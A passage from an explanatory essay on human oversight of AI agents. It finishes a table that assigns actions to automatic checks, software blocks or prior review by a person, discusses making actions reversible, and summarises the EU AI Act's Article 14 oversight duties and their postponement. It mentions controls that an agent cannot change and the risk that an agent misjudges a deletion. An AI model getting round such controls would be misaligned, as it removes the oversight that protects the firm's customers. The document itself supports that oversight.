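| No | Small | The automatic check or a narrow standing permission | Email the weekly stock list to the warehouse |
| No | Large, and a simple rule covers it | Software blocks it, and the agent cannot change the rule | Send customer data outside the firm |
| No | Large, and it takes judgement | A person who knows the subject, before the action | Delete the merged records for good |

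The firm should classify actions in advance and enforce the classification through access rights, because an agent that misunderstands a deletion may also misjudge how serious it is. The firm can also move decisions up the table by making them reversible. If the agent works on a copy, the analyst can correct a bad merge before it affects anyone, and she has only one irreversible decision left to make.

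The last row must stay short so the analyst can give each decision proper attention. She can do that for three a week if the evidence is attached, but 50 a day, most of them harmless, would recreate the permission prompts the firm meant to replace.

Whether a decision should stay with a person depends on more than reversibility and harm. Only the firm can decide whether a couple counts as one customer, even if it could easily undo the merge, because that choice determines what a correct result is. A person should make such decisions when reviewing the plan, before the agent builds on its own answer. That person must also be able to judge the question. If the analyst cannot read a database script, the firm should ask a colleague who can or limit what the script can access.

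### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law will require effective human oversight for some AI systems. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, providers must design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As appropriate to the situation, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
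- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- intervene or stop the system safely

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context in which people use it. It does not generally require a person to approve every action, so it probably leaves room for automatic checks on routine steps. The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it. Separate confirmation matters because pairs who watched the same instruments in Skitka's experiment did no better than individuals.

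Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use. The category includes systems for hiring, grading students and assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices and machinery. A coding agent or an agent that merges customer records would not normally fall under Article 14. An agent that the mail-order firm used to assess which customers can safely buy on credit probably would.

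These duties were due to apply from August 2026, the date Li and colleagues still give, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus has postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Mitchell and colleagues object that frameworks of this kind list what overseers must be able to do, with little discussion of whether they realistically can. One such requirement is awareness of automation bias, but Skitka's lesson on it did not help students notice events that the aid failed to announce. A firm could give its credit reviewers the same lesson, and they might still overlook whatever the agent leaves out.
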